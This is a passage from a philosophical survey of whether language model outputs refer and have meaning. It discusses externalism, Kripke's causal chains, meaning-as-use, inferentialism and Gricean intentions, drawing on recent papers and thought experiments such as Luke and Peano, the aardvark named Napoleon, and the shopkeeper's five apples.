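Luke may still have a true belief about Peano, that his contemporaries called him "Peano". Mandelkern and Linzen, following Kripke, answer that this belief could have been false too, and Luke would still have referred to him. For example, people might have started calling him "Peano" only after his death.

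The argument is a reply to the objection that a model receives only form. The strings in its training data have histories, and these can determine what the strings refer to even if the model has no access to the histories. Luke has no access to his word's history either. He would wrongly say that the word goes back to the man who discovered the incompleteness proof.

Step 6 is conditional, and Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have established that models meet the condition. They argue that critics should ask whether a model belongs to a speech community, a group whose use of a word goes back to the thing, rather than whether it has tasted apples or can sort them from oranges. The evidence that models do belong is that chatbots use language in fairly ordinary ways and respond sensibly to what people say. In a draft of the paper, they accept that a model might belong to many communities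 at once, which could leave some of its words indeterminate, but they think people are in the same position on a smaller scale.

They close with Izzy, who is shut in a sensory deprivation chamber at birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. In time he sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" and the false sentence about Peano. They expect most people would say that he has joined the speech community and is referring to Peano. If so, isolation alone doesn't prevent reference. But readers naturally suppose that Izzy wants to get out, and a critic can say that his words seem to refer for that reason. The case is better evidence that reference doesn't require the senses than that a word's history is sufficient for it.

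### Putnam's machine

Putnam, who supplied several of these cases, came to the opposite conclusion about machines. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), he imagined a machine that takes in and produces sentences but has no eyes, ears or limbs. Even if nobody could tell its replies from a person's, he thought, this wouldn't show that it referred to anything. Seeing an apple can lead a person to say so, and saying that they will buy apples can lead them to go to a shop. The machine has neither connection, so two such machines could go on exchanging sentences about apples even if the rest of the world disappeared.

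He considered the reply that the machine is connected to apples through its programmers, who have seen some, but thought that this connection was too weak. The machine would talk the same way if all the apples in the world vanished.

If Putnam's demand applied to each word separately, Luke couldn't refer to Peano, because he can't see Peano or do anything to him. The demand has to apply to a speaker's language as a whole. Luke, small children and blind adults then meet it, because many of their words are connected to things they perceive or act on, while a model trained only on text fails. So this condition, like Harnad's, excludes some machines without excluding people. It is harder to show why the condition should be necessary. A prisoner who gets no news would also go on talking about apples after they had vanished, and his word would still refer to them.

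Putnam's machine also differs from a language model in how it got its words. He pictured programmers writing rules, whereas a model's use of "apple" comes from an enormous number of sentences that people wrote because they had grown, bought or eaten apples. If apples vanished, people would write about it, and later models would reflect the change. Systems that take in photographs and search the web already have some of the connections to the world that Putnam's machine lacked. Mandelkern and Linzen treat ordinary conversation as evidence that a machine belongs to the linguistic community. Putnam's example weakens that evidence, because a machine could converse well for reasons that have nothing to do with apples, and the origin of its words is much better evidence.

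### Why "water" doesn't refer to oxygen

Gary Ostertag argues in *Language Models and Externalism* (2025) that a word's history can't explain its reference by itself. He compares this to explaining why John got paresis, a disease that develops in about one in ten people with untreated syphilis and in no one else. John's untreated syphilis explains why he got paresis and his friends José and Maryan, who never had syphilis, didn't. It doesn't explain why he got paresis and another person with untreated syphilis didn't.

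In the same way, history explains why "water" refers to H2O rather than XYZ, since people on Earth have never come across XYZ, but it doesn't explain why the word refers to H2O rather than oxygen. Every sample of water that people have come across contained oxygen, so the word's history connects it to oxygen as well as to H2O.

One repair Ostertag considers is that ordinary speakers may defer to chemists, who use "water" only for pure samples of H2O. But a chemist who asks a colleague for warm water to heat a flask doesn't want a pure sample, and in an experiment that is sensitive to isotopes she may want something more specific than H2O. To say which of the chemists' uses count, the externalist seems to have to appeal to the beliefs and abilities that the theory was supposed to do without.

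This is the same problem as Quine's rabbit, with oxygen in place of undetached rabbit parts, and it applies to everyone who says "water". No child and few adults could explain why their word doesn't refer to oxygen. Something must have settled what the word refers to, perhaps early speakers' intention to name a kind of liquid, or Lewis's natural properties. Whatever did so, the reference was settled before any living child learned the word or any model trained on it. So Ostertag's objection is good against the claim that history creates reference from nothing, but weaker against the claim that a model inherits reference.

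Ostertag's other objection concerns inheritance. Kripke required an intention at every link of the causal chain that passes on a word's reference. Ostertag accepts that model outputs could refer if models had such intentions, or if Kripke was wrong to require them, but he doubts that either is true.

### An aardvark called Napoleon

Kripke's condition is that someone who learns a name must intend to refer by it to whatever his source referred to. A man who likes the sound of "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) use this example against Mandelkern and Linzen, whom they read as relying on the principle that a word has its usual meaning whenever the user acquired it by interacting with a community that uses it that way. The aardvark's owner did acquire "Napoleon"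 from such a community, so the principle implies that he refers to the emperor when he calls his pet.

So the principle is too simple. It could be mended by requiring that a speaker intend to follow earlier users, or only that the speaker not intend to depart from them. The aardvark example doesn't show which requirement is right, because the owner meets neither.

Children are a better test of whether reference needs an intention, because a three-year-old who repeats "Napoleon" after her father has no thoughts about speech communities. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that if reference needs an intention, it must be a very undemanding one, and they leave open whether a model could have it. They warn against asking more of models than of children. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that the intention can be implicit. When someone learns "Peano" from a web page, she acquires a concept that she can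 combine with others, and that concept explains her later uses of the name. If she names an aardvark Peano, she needs a new concept to explain her use of the name for the animal. A child can have concepts like these, so requiring such an intention doesn't make children's words meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a model has anything that plays this role.

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, the philosopher Steffen Koch (2025) argues that a model can refer with a name without intending to conform to other speakers' use of it. He assumes for the sake of argument that models have no mental states at all, and he distinguishes learning a name from using it afterwards. People mostly use names automatically, and it would be odd to say that each use of "Obama" comes with a fresh intention to conform. Once someone has learned a name, it keeps its reference unless she forms a contrary intention.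 Learning is different, because something has to make the learner's future uses continue the past ones. An intention does this in people, and Koch thinks training does it in a model, because developers build models to go on using words as the training texts use them. Kripke required the intention in order to exclude people who depart from a practice, and Koch answers that a system that simply continues the practice doesn't need one.

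Koch extends the argument to words such as "gold", "tiger" and "money", whose reference people can fix by pointing to examples and then pass on like a name. This extension leaves out words such as "and", "every" and "must", which don't stand for things in the same way.

The philosopher Mitchell Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (2025), doubts that models use words "in just the same way" as the texts they learned from. Models learn by building vectors, which is probably not how children learn, and a text-only model can't look at a beach ball and call it red. Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, replies that his own claim was about continuing a practice, not about the mechanism. Someone who can't see beach balls, or can't apologise, can still refer to people by name.

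Koch has the stronger argument here, but he doesn't explain carefully enough what counts as "continuing the practice." A user can change how a model uses a name from its training texts. If she says that her aardvark is called Napoleon, the chatbot will use the name for the aardvark for the rest of the conversation. It is still continuing a person's use of the name, but that person is now the user. Cases in which nobody supplied the name are harder. Chatbots sometimes cite scholars who don't exist, and a model that makes up such a name isn't continuing anyone's use of it. The natural conclusion is that the name refers to nobody, even if someone happens to have it. Koch's theory implies this too, so his argument covers only names that someone supplied.

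Green prefers to avoid intentions and chains. He borrows the philosopher J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, which is uttering words as words of a language with a certain grammar, whether or not one understands them. Green can say the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that it consists of a noun and a verb. It still means that the dog barks, and he may have said something true. If dust settled in the shape of the sentence, there would be no words, because grammar had no part in producing the shape. Models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that their words have their usual meanings.

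Koch answers that Austin's definition still requires intentions, since a speaker has to utter the words *as* belonging to a language. A cough that sounds like "go" isn't a use of the word. He also imagines making up the name "Buguhajorishka" when, somewhere, a person has that name. He is a competent speaker of English, but he hasn't referred to that person. This shows that grammar can't be what connects a name to its bearer. It also explains why Green's Swahili example is convincing. When Green says "mbwa", he refers to dogs because he got the word from people who use it for dogs, and Mandelkern and Linzen rely on that history.

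### Names that many people share

Gareth Evans proposed another externalist theory, in which a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information that speakers associate with it. One of his examples was "Madagascar", which was apparently a name for part of the African mainland until Marco Polo misunderstood a report and applied it to the island. Polo meant to follow earlier users, so Kripke's chain should lead to the mainland, but the name now refers to the island. On Evans's theory, this is because most of the information speakers now associate with the name comes from the island.

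The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever adapted this idea for machines in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). They argue that theories of reference include features peculiar to people, such as intentions, but can work without them. On their version, a system can refer to the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a model has just one vector for the name "Muhammad", though millions of people share the name. If no single person is the dominant source of that vector, the name would refer to nobody. If the dominant source is a famous boxer, the model would refer to him even when it told some other Muhammad his credit score.

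This is a good objection to the principle as Cappelen and Dever state it, because the principle mentions only training. But the model receives the customer's details during the conversation, so the obvious repair is to count those details too. The name also has a single vector only until the network starts adjusting each occurrence to its context. Mandelkern and Linzen cite research on BERT, an earlier language model, which found that the vectors for an ambiguous word form separate clusters for its different senses. The vector for "kiwi" in "Kim won't eat the kiwi" could therefore fall in the cluster for the fruit or the one for the bird. Whether such clusters also separate two people with the same name would depend on how much the model had read about each.

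People manage with shared names by keeping their information about each bearer separate, though they sometimes fail to. Green mentions "Aristotle", the name of both the philosopher and the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. When a model uses the name in a sentence about the four causes, it refers to the philosopher, and in a sentence about Jackie Onassis it probably refers to the magnate. In other sentences, there may be no fact about which of them it refers to. Green thinks human speakers are also sometimes ambiguous without noticing.

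Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a human case in which Sita overhears somebody say that a bat is stuck in the window, and doesn't know whether this means the animal or the sports equipment. Later she reports, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that what she has reported depends on what the first speaker meant, and that she may not know what that is. They think such cases are rare, but this one shows that when a speaker can't resolve an ambiguity, what somebody else meant can still resolve it. The same could happen when a model repeats a single source. It can't always happen when a model's sentence blends thousands of sources, because the sources may have meant different things.

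Jumbly Grindrod, who criticised Coelho Mollo and Millière for giving so much weight to the end of training, thinks that theories of public language suit models better than theories of mental states. One of the two he uses comes from Evans's later work, which distinguishes the producers of a naming practice, who know the person and can recognise them, from its consumers, who pick up the name and rely on the producers. Almost everyone alive is a consumer of the name "Napoleon", and Grindrod thinks a language model can be one too. The critic can again ask whether a consumer must intend to join the practice, which is the question the aardvark example raised.

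The other theory, from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, avoids that question. She holds that words, like hearts, get their functions from their history. People keep copying "Madrid" because earlier uses helped speakers and listeners coordinate on the city, so the function of new copies is to do the same. The function belongs to the word, and each copy inherits it from the copies it came from. A child who repeats a word she barely understands produces such a copy. If a model's "Madrid" is also such a copy, it has the same function, even if no state inside the model does. The ants' trail does not inherit a function this way, because it is not a copy of anything.

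### Copies and new names

Copying doesn't usually require a mind. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) start from a view they call bibliotechnism, that language models are tools for transmitting what people have written, like libraries and printing presses. If a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to Shakespeare, and so does the same word in every printed copy of the biography. It still refers to him if a loose page blows into a faulty photocopier that copies it by accident. The copy's meaning is derivative, because it depends on the original's.

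Models write sentences that no one has written before, which is an obvious difficulty. Lederman and Mahowald address it with simpler programs. One program picks single words at random from a library and copies each one. Each copied word still refers, but if the words formed "Shakespeare was born in 1564" by chance, they think the string as a whole would mean nothing. Another program takes a sentence from a human author and replaces each name with another from the library. It might turn the sentence about Shakespeare into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". Even if nobody has ever written that sentence, it is plainly false, so it means something. The program has kept the grammatical structure of the original, which combines the copied words into a meaningful sentence.

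They suggest that a new sentence can have derivative meaning if the program that produces it is causally sensitive to the right features of its sources. A rough test is whether the program would reliably produce text with a given feature if its sources had that feature, and text without it if they didn't. For large models, the relevant feature is intelligibility, meaning that somebody could understand the text according to the conventions of its language.

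Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning but deny that models pass this test. They imagine a community whose language, English*, has the same grammar as English but very different meanings, and whose texts happen to have the same statistics. A model trained on those texts would end up with the same parameters and output as one trained on English. They conclude that the model is sensitive only to statistics.

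The argument proves too much, because it would also make photocopies meaningless. A photocopier responds only to shapes, so it would produce the same marks from a page of English* as from a page of English, but its copies would mean whatever the originals meant. English* is also intelligible to the people who speak it. The example changes what the sources mean but keeps them intelligible, so it doesn't test whether a model would start producing nonsense if its sources were nonsense, as it very likely would.

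A better objection, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye also make, is that a copy must preserve the original. If someone copies out Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* by hand and makes enough mistakes, the result no longer carries her meaning. Most of what a model writes has no single original to preserve. Lederman and Mahowald's name-swapping program suggests that this matters less than it seems, since individual words and grammatical patterns can come from different places. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues against Koch that models' names don't join human chains, but still holds that a model's outputs can have meaning and be true or false.

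Lederman and Mahowald then raise a case that copying can't explain. Models seem able to invent a name for something new and go on using it. Suppose a chatbot writes three short programs, calls one of them "Dorvane", and later reports that Dorvane has a bug. No text in the training data uses "Dorvane" for that program, so the name can't have inherited its reference. The reference would be easy to explain if the chatbot had beliefs, desires and intentions, and had decided what to call the program. According to interpretationism, a theory in the philosophy of mind, a system has such states if and only if supposing that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should count invented names as some evidence that models have intentions.

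The strength of the evidence depends on interpretationism, which many philosophers reject. A more modest explanation starts from Kripke's view that people can introduce a name by description, as a chatbot appears to do when it writes "I'll call the second program Dorvane". The words "the second program" could have their usual meaning through their history, and the new name could get its reference from them. Koch finds it plausible that a model could bring a new name into the language in this way. The explanation still requires something that makes the sentence an act of naming and not just a string that resembles one. A four-year-old who names her teddy bear meets that requirement without any idea of how naming works, and on the ordinary view she meets it because she intends to name the bear.

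### Whether words refer at all

All of this assumes that reference is a relation between words and things. The language researchers Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy reject this assumption in *On the referential capacity of language models*, drawing on the linguist Noam Chomsky. In their view, people refer to things by using words, but the words themselves don't refer to anything. A word is more like an instruction to the mind to call up and combine concepts. Two people understand each other because their individual languages overlap enough, and they don't need a shared language whose words are linked to the world. On this view, neither a chatbot's words nor Luke's refer to anything.

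Baggio and Murphy also think that externalists generalise from a few convenient examples. It is fairly clear what "Peano" would go back to, but much less clear what "democracy" or "love" would. Words such as "here" and "now" depend on the speaker's situation, and a model has no obvious location for "here" to pick out. They are right that Luke's case doesn't cover these words. A lost child who says "I'm here" refers to the place simply by being in it, even though she has no idea where she is, and a chatbot can't do that.

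Their alternative has trouble with Luke, though. They agree that his message is false and that he comes across as referring to Peano. But if the person does the referring, something must connect Luke to Peano, and his beliefs don't, because they fit Gödel. Baggio and Murphy say that the reader's understanding supplies the connection, yet Luke was wrong about Peano before anybody opened his message. To explain this, they too would need facts outside Luke's head, most obviously the history of the name.

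They also want to be able to judge what machines write, and they point out that nobody could say which parts of a chatbot's biography of Peano were true if it weren't about him. They propose that a model's text can be *about* Peano, or about electrons, without the model or its words referring to them, though Mandelkern and Linzen would call this relation reference. A reader could then look up where Peano taught and correct the biography, just as she could correct Luke.

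## Meaning as use and as a place among other words

Tracing a word back to a thing works best for names and much less well for "five", "and" or "justice". People use "and" without trouble, though nobody can point to the thing it stands for. Many philosophers have therefore looked for meaning in what people do with words. They have meant at least three different things by the slogan "meaning is use". The slogan seems to favour language models, which learn from an enormous record of people using words, but a model can satisfy one sense of it and fail another.

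### What a shopkeeper does with "five"

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) describes a shopkeeper who receives a slip marked "five red apples". He opens a drawer marked "apples", finds the colour sample for "red" in a table, and recites the numbers up to five, taking out an apple of that colour for each number. If someone asks what "five" means, Wittgenstein answers that the story was not about any such thing, only about how the word is used.

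Wittgenstein called the whole made up of words and the actions that go with them a language-game. A word has its use only within an activity, just as a rod and lever make a brake only with the rest of the mechanism. So "use" here doesn't mean which words tend to occur near which others. Ruy J.G.B. (2025), in *Meaning as Use, Application, Employment, Purpose, Usefulness*, finds that Wittgenstein linked meaning with purpose and usefulness from his earliest writings to his last. On this view a speaker must be able to take part in an activity that people can do rightly or wrongly, and thinking that one is doing it rightly isn't enough. An observer can often spot mistakes because participants react to them, for example by correcting a slip of the tongue.

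The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars described a word's role in more detail in *Meaning as Functional Classification*. He held that to say the German "fünf" means five is to say that it does the job in German that "five" does in English. The job includes moves from seeing to speaking, from one sentence to another, and from speaking to acting. For example, the shopkeeper sees the apples and says "five", concludes that there are more than four, and hands over five after saying that he will. Gauker (2025) complains that Sellars never clearly explains what these moves are.

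Robert Brandom, who built on Sellars, explains meaning through the commitments speakers take on when they assert something. Other people keep track of what each speaker has committed to and is entitled to claim. A shopkeeper who tells a customer that a bag holds five apples isn't entitled to add that it holds only three, and the customer can count the apples and demand any that are missing. This theory, called inferentialism, requires speakers whom others can hold to what they say.

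According to conceptual role semantics, a word's meaning consists in the role that the associated concept plays in an individual's reasoning and, in some versions, in guiding her actions. A speaker means five by "five" if she is disposed to infer "five" from "two and three", "more than four" from "five", and so on. Her internal states must be related in the right way, but no one else needs to be involved.

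### Meaning without reference

This last view is the most promising for language models. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) use it in *Meaning without reference in large language models* to answer Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment. They argue that the thought experiment assumes meaning depends on reference, although people understand many expressions that refer to nothing. For example, San Francisco has no king, but anyone who knows the city can reason about where its king would live.

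Their best example is the postage stamp. A country could make its stamps of clear glass, or bigger than a house for very large packages, and intelligent ants might use a chemical signal as a stamp. Nobody considers these possibilities when learning the word, but people can recognise each as a stamp because a stamp is roughly something people pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered. When credit cards changed what counts as paying, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

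A model that has learned these links has learned part of what "stamp" means. Piantadosi and Hill think we can't tell from a model's architecture or training data whether it has learned them, because that depends on how its internal states relate to one another. A model can learn these relations from text because people's concepts produced the text, much as measurements of the moon's movement can support a theory of gravity because gravity produced the movement. Piantadosi and Hill don't claim that models learn all of a word's meaning. The octopus's concept of a coconut doesn't include what coconuts look like, and they treat reference as one aspect of a word's role and think it matters for some words. That allows for Putnam's Twin Earth, where two people's concepts of "water" play the same role but refer to different liquids.

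The phrase "King of San Francisco" has no referent, but it is meaningful partly because there are kings and there is a San Francisco. It therefore doesn't show that a whole vocabulary could be meaningful without referents.

Models do well on "five", though. They infer "five" from "two and three" and treat "five" and "fewer than four" as incompatible, which most toddlers can't do. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, defends this kind of competence using the philosopher Huw Price's distinction between two kinds of representation. A fuel gauge represents petrol because the needle varies with the level in the tank. The sentence "The cat is on the mat" also has logical relations to other sentences. It implies that something is on the mat and conflicts with "The cat is outside". Leighton argues that models can make such inferences, even if they lack causal contact with cats. After "Whales are mammals",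 for example, a model gives "Whales are warm-blooded" a high probability.

But one word can make another probable without any inference between them, as "salt" does with "pepper". People have such associations too, so a conceptual role theorist needs a way to tell them apart from reasoning. The obvious difference is that it is a mistake to say that there are five apples and deny that there are more than four, but not to say "salt" and leave out "pepper". Drawing the distinction this way relies on the standards of correctness that Wittgenstein and Brandom began with.

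### "And" and the AND-gate

Logic words are the easiest case for conceptual role semantics, because two rules seem to give the whole meaning of "and". Anyone who accepts A and accepts B may conclude "A and B". Anyone who accepts "A and B" may conclude A, and may conclude B. On this view, a speaker who reliably reasons with a word in this way means "and" by it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye grant that this may be right about people, and that models conform to the rules, but they deny that a model's "and" means anything. They argue that the rules are templates, which describe reasoning only if A and B stand for propositions, things that can be true or false. Otherwise the rules fit an AND-gate, a circuit component that outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. The 1s and 0s might be high and low voltages, or bright and dim lights, which don't mean "and". Since Hattiangadi and Schoubye have already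 argued that models' outputs express no propositions, they conclude that a model's "and" has no propositions to join.

The pattern is even less informative than this suggests. If 1 stands for "false" instead of "true", the same gate computes "or".

| Input A | Input B | Output | Reading 1 as "true" | Reading 1 as "false" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | false and false is false | true or true is true |
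| 0 | 1 | 0 | false and true is false | true or false is true |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | true and false is false | false or true is true |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | true and true is true | false or false is false |

The same is true of human brains. A nerve cell that fires only when two others fire is an AND-gate, but it computes "or" if firing stands for falsehood. If the pattern of firing had to supply the meaning by itself, no human "and" would mean anything either. Hattiangadi and Schoubye avoid this result because they think that people's "and" joins thoughts that already have content. But then the AND-gate adds nothing to their case against models, which depends entirely on their earlier claim that models' sentences express no propositions. If "Madrid is the capital of Spain" gets its usual content from the history of its words, a model that joins it to "Paris is the capital of France" with "and" meets the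 requirements of the rules for "and".

The objection does count against a theory on which conceptual role supplies all the meaning of every word, for people as much as for machines. The two rules don't distinguish "and" from "or" on their own. Someone who asserts "It's raining and it's cold" will go on to assert "It's raining". But someone who *denies* "It's raining or it's cold" will go on to deny "It's raining", which is the same pattern. So the rules pick out "and" only if the speaker is asserting rather than denying, and something besides the rules has to make that so. Brandom would say that an assertion is a commitment that others can hold the speaker to.

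### Training, correction and answering for a claim

Wittgenstein says that children learn their first words by training and not by explanation, and that a teacher influences a pupil through examples, agreement, rejection and encouragement. That sounds a little like training a language model on human ratings. But he also says that training explains only how somebody came to follow a signpost, and that nobody follows a signpost unless people have a custom of using them. By that standard, correction alone cannot make a child or a model a participant. What they have learned to do must also belong to a practice in which it counts as right or wrong.

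Pretraining involves hardly any correction. If a page in the training data reads "two and two make five", the program penalises the model for predicting "four". Ratings and automatic checks come closer to correction, since a rater may reject "five" because the answer is four. But the training program then simply adjusts the parameters, whereas a child whose father tells her she has miscounted can object that he dropped one.

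Something more like her exchange happens when a user corrects a model. In Leighton's example, a user tells a model that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney, and the model apologises and corrects itself. Leighton counts this as sensitivity to norms but not as responsibility, which would require the model to recognise the claim as its own commitment. In a new conversation, the model may repeat the mistake. It may also resolve a dilemma one way today and the other way tomorrow, without any pressure to reconcile the two answers.

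A person with severe amnesia would do the same. He might unknowingly contradict what he said ten minutes ago, but he still made a claim each time, and anybody in the room could have disputed it. Leighton considers models that store notes between conversations and replies that retrieving a commitment isn't owning it. That may be right, but then the difference between the model and a person would be self-awareness rather than memory, and neither the repeated mistakes nor the notes can show whether the model has it.

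Fenoglio's *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that conversations with models are a new, one-sided kind of language-game. Only the human enforces standards of correctness, only humans answer for the model's output, and that output counts for something only when people take it up. Suppose a chatbot that handles grocery orders puts four apples in a basket and reports five. The customer notices and the shop refunds her, but the chatbot has no obligation to anyone. Fenoglio thinks greater ability could never change this, because taking part in a practice depends on position, not capacity, so no behaviour could prove that a system takes part. He leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a position.

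He is right about who is held responsible. The blogger anotherpanacea, in *Denotation Without Answerability*, discusses a lawyer whose brief cited *Matter of Bourguignon*, a case that a language model had invented. The lawyer had to answer for it because she, not the model, had been admitted to the bar. But who is responsible doesn't determine what the words mean. The customer's complaint, like Amanda Guinzburg's about ChatGPT, makes sense only if the report meant something. The customer doesn't choose what "five" means, and she would have misread the report if she had taken "five" to mean four.

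*Saying More Than They Know* (2026) applies Brandom's ideas to the related problem of text that states claims more strongly than the evidence warrants. A reader may use such a claim as a premise, although whoever produced it will never have to defend it. This is a defect of machine text, but people who overstate things in print often go unchallenged too.

The agents in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) began with no language and learned to communicate with one another because they received rewards for succeeding at a task. They came to use a particular signal for their own state, though nobody had given them that rule. The paper concludes that their code qualifies as a language-game because it involves regular use, public standards of correctness and a coordinated activity. Fenoglio would disagree, since he argues that conventions that arise among interacting models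 aren't norms until people take them up when overseeing or evaluating the models.

Requiring outsiders to approve a convention asks too much, because the first human speakers had no outsiders to approve theirs. A more serious doubt is that regular signals and success at a task aren't enough for meaning, since the dances honeybees use to direct one another to flowers have both. Wittgenstein's observer looked for players who treat some moves as mistakes, and a lower reward for a failed signal isn't the same as another agent objecting to it.

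### People who only half take part

A three-year-old can recite "one, two, three, four, five" and then grab a handful when her father asks for five apples. Wittgenstein notes that a child has to learn the number series by heart and also learn its use, and she has done only the first. She can infer little from "five" except that it comes after "four", and nobody holds her to "I ate five" as they would hold an adult. All three views imply that she has barely begun to mean five. Yet when her father says "No, that's three", he is correcting her, so "five" already means the same thing when she says it as when he does.

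Like Putnam with "beech", she is relying on people who know the word better. She is on her way to taking part fully, as a defender of human uniqueness can point out, and that is a good reason to keep correcting her. But the word's meaning doesn't depend on her progress, since a child who never learned to count would still have been wrong about the apples. If the word can get its meaning from other speakers despite her poor grasp of it, a chatbot's better grasp can hardly stop its words from doing the same.

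A worshipper who knows no Latin may recite the creed that begins "Credo in unum Deum". She can't draw any conclusions from the words, so they play almost no role in her reasoning, but reciting them may commit her. If she recites them on joining the church, the congregation can reproach her years later for abandoning the faith she professed. A chatbot, by contrast, can translate the creed and explain what each clause implies, but it professes nothing. Leighton makes a similar point about priests and officials, whose words depend more on their role than on their private psychology.

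The creed shows that a person can have inferential ability or commitment without the other, so a theory that required both of every speaker would exclude her. Her words still mean that she believes in one God, just as Green's Swahili sentence still meant that the dog barks. It is less clear what she herself means by them. Wittgenstein imagined two people from a tribe without games who translate a game of chess into yells and stamping, and he asked what right anyone would have to call it a game. There is a stronger case for saying that the worshipper means something by her words, because she says them as part of a church and a long history of professing the creed.

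The remaining case is a speaker whom nobody holds to account. Suppose a king looks at six ships and says there are five, and no courtier dares to contradict him. He is still wrong, so "five" still meant five. A follower of Brandom can reply that the courtiers are silently keeping score. But if silent judgement is enough, chatbots also meet the standard, since their users judge what they write.

Courts in the American slave states generally refused to hear enslaved people testify against white people. What those witnesses had to say was true or false whatever the court decided. This is awkward for Fenoglio, who describes standing in a practice as something that people confer. He can correctly answer that enslaved people held one another to account outside the courtroom. But a court that refused to hear them was mistaken about them, and that mistake was possible because they were already able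 to make claims and defend them. If such abilities can show that a community was wrong to exclude a speaker, then a machine's abilities can't be irrelevant in principle, as Fenoglio says they are, though they might still be insufficient.

### If nobody's language reaches beyond language

Some writers deny that meaning requires a connection with things, even for people. They often start from the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, whose *Course in General Linguistics* appeared in 1916. He described a language as a system of signs in which each sign gets its value from its contrasts with the others. French "mouton" covers both the animal and its meat, while English "sheep" doesn't, because English also has "mutton". This is a point about how languages divide things up, and a French farmer who says "mouton" can still be talking about the animal in front of him. But a language model's vectors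 look very like such a system without the speakers or the things they talk about.

In *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, the cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz argues that language models show how human language works too. A text model can talk even though it has learned only where "red" falls in relation to words like "blood", "firetruck" and "stop", and nothing about redness. He concludes that language generates its own continuations, and that this also best explains human speech, since people often begin sentences without knowing how they will end. On his view, meaning comes from the part language plays in producing more language, mental imagery and coordinated action.

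He opens with a story about clay tablets from a lost civilisation. Somebody finds an algorithm that predicts the right half of each tablet from the left, but people would still ask what the symbols mean. The story undermines his argument, because the algorithm wouldn't reveal whether the tablets recorded debts or prayers, and the people who wrote them presumably knew.

Borchmann's *Language Models Model Language* (2025) reaches a similar position by drawing on the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak. Mańczak rejected Saussure's view of language as an abstract system and defined language as everything that people say and write, shaped above all by how often they use each item. Frequent use wore the Latin "ambulare" (to walk) down to "aller" in French, while a rarer use relating to horses survived almost intact as "ambler". Borchmann argues that a model only needs to master the links between "justice"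 and words such as "fairness", "law" and "crime" to use "justice" correctly, and that asking for more is like demanding that a calculator understand 1 + 2.

A calculator is useful whether or not it understands anything, so the comparison supports using the model but doesn't help settle the question of meaning. Mańczak himself did not treat language as made only of relations, since he held that people can define most words using others but must take the meaning of some as self-evident, like axioms. These words have the same role as the basic vocabulary that Harnad wanted to ground in the senses, and calling them axioms doesn't explain what connects them to anything.

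According to John Bishop's comment on Barenholtz's essay, Roy Harris, an Oxford linguist who developed an approach called integrationism, also rejected the idea that words are fixed labels which carry thoughts from one mind to another, and also saw language as something people do. But Harris held that people make meaning afresh each time, as individuals with bodies and histories in a particular situation. Bishop thinks Harris would have said that models find structure in an archive of past speech, and that the archive isn't language. On this reading, Harris could reject fixed labels and still distinguish people from models.

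People use words to find and change things in the world, which counts against the idea that language never refers to anything outside itself. Wittgenstein's shopper comes home with apples. A man who hears "The keys are under the mat" lifts the mat, and if he sees bare floor, the floor is the reason for what he says next. Barenholtz can accept this, since by Bishop's account he counts perceptual confirmation as part of what a sentence such as "There is a chair in the living room" can generate. But whether the confirmation comes depends on whether there is a chair, so the sentence is about the living room.

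A model that only continues text could do nothing with the shopping slip except add to it. It resembles a people Wittgenstein imagined, whose sounds have no regular connection with their actions. He thought their sounds had too little regularity to be called a language. A system that can operate a grocer's website is different. Sellars thought that a language must also map the world reliably. Following him, anotherpanacea points out that a model connected to a database, a camera or a laboratory instrument may belong to a larger system whose statements can be corrected against the world. If such a system reports that it has ordered five apples but the basket holds four, it can check the basket and add another.

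## Whether speakers intend what their words say

A shopping system may report five apples, find four in the basket and add another without trying to tell anyone anything. Critics who argue from intention think this separates it from a shopkeeper. Philosophers have given speakers' intentions a central place in theories of meaning since the 1950s. But people don't always intend what their words say either, and psychologists have tested how well speakers know what they have said.

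### What intentions are supposed to do

Paul Grice illustrated communicative intention with two pictures. Suppose a man wants Mr X to believe that Mr Y has been too familiar with Mrs X. He could show Mr X a photograph of the two of them, and Mr X would draw the conclusion himself, whatever he thought the man was up to. Or he could sketch the scene, which would tell Mr X nothing unless he realised that the man was trying to inform him. For Grice, the man means something by the sketch but not by the photograph. On his 1957 account, a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends three things:

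1. The utterance should produce a response in an audience, such as a belief.
2. The audience should recognise that she intends this.
3. That recognition should be part of the audience's reason for responding as she wants.

The photograph works without the third.

Grice also hoped to explain what words mean in terms of what people in general intend to communicate with them. This makes word meaning depend on somebody's intentions, but it doesn't require an intention behind every utterance. If "it's raining" means what it does because of what English speakers usually intend by it, the words can keep that meaning when somebody says them to test a microphone.

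David Kaplan argued in *Words* (1990) that even which word a person has uttered is "a matter of intention". Spelling doesn't settle whether two marks are the same word, since "colour" and "color" are one word, while "base" meaning bottom and "base" meaning low are two. Kaplan thought of a word as something that people pass on to one another. He imagined an experiment in which people hear a name, count to five and repeat it. Someone with a speech defect might produce a sound quite unlike "Rudolf" and still be repeating the name. But someone who ignored the experimenter and recited names from his own list would not be repeating anything, even if one of his sounds happened to match. If Kaplan is right, a chatbot without intentions hasn't even used the word "Madrid", let alone referred to the city with it.

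### Bats and boots

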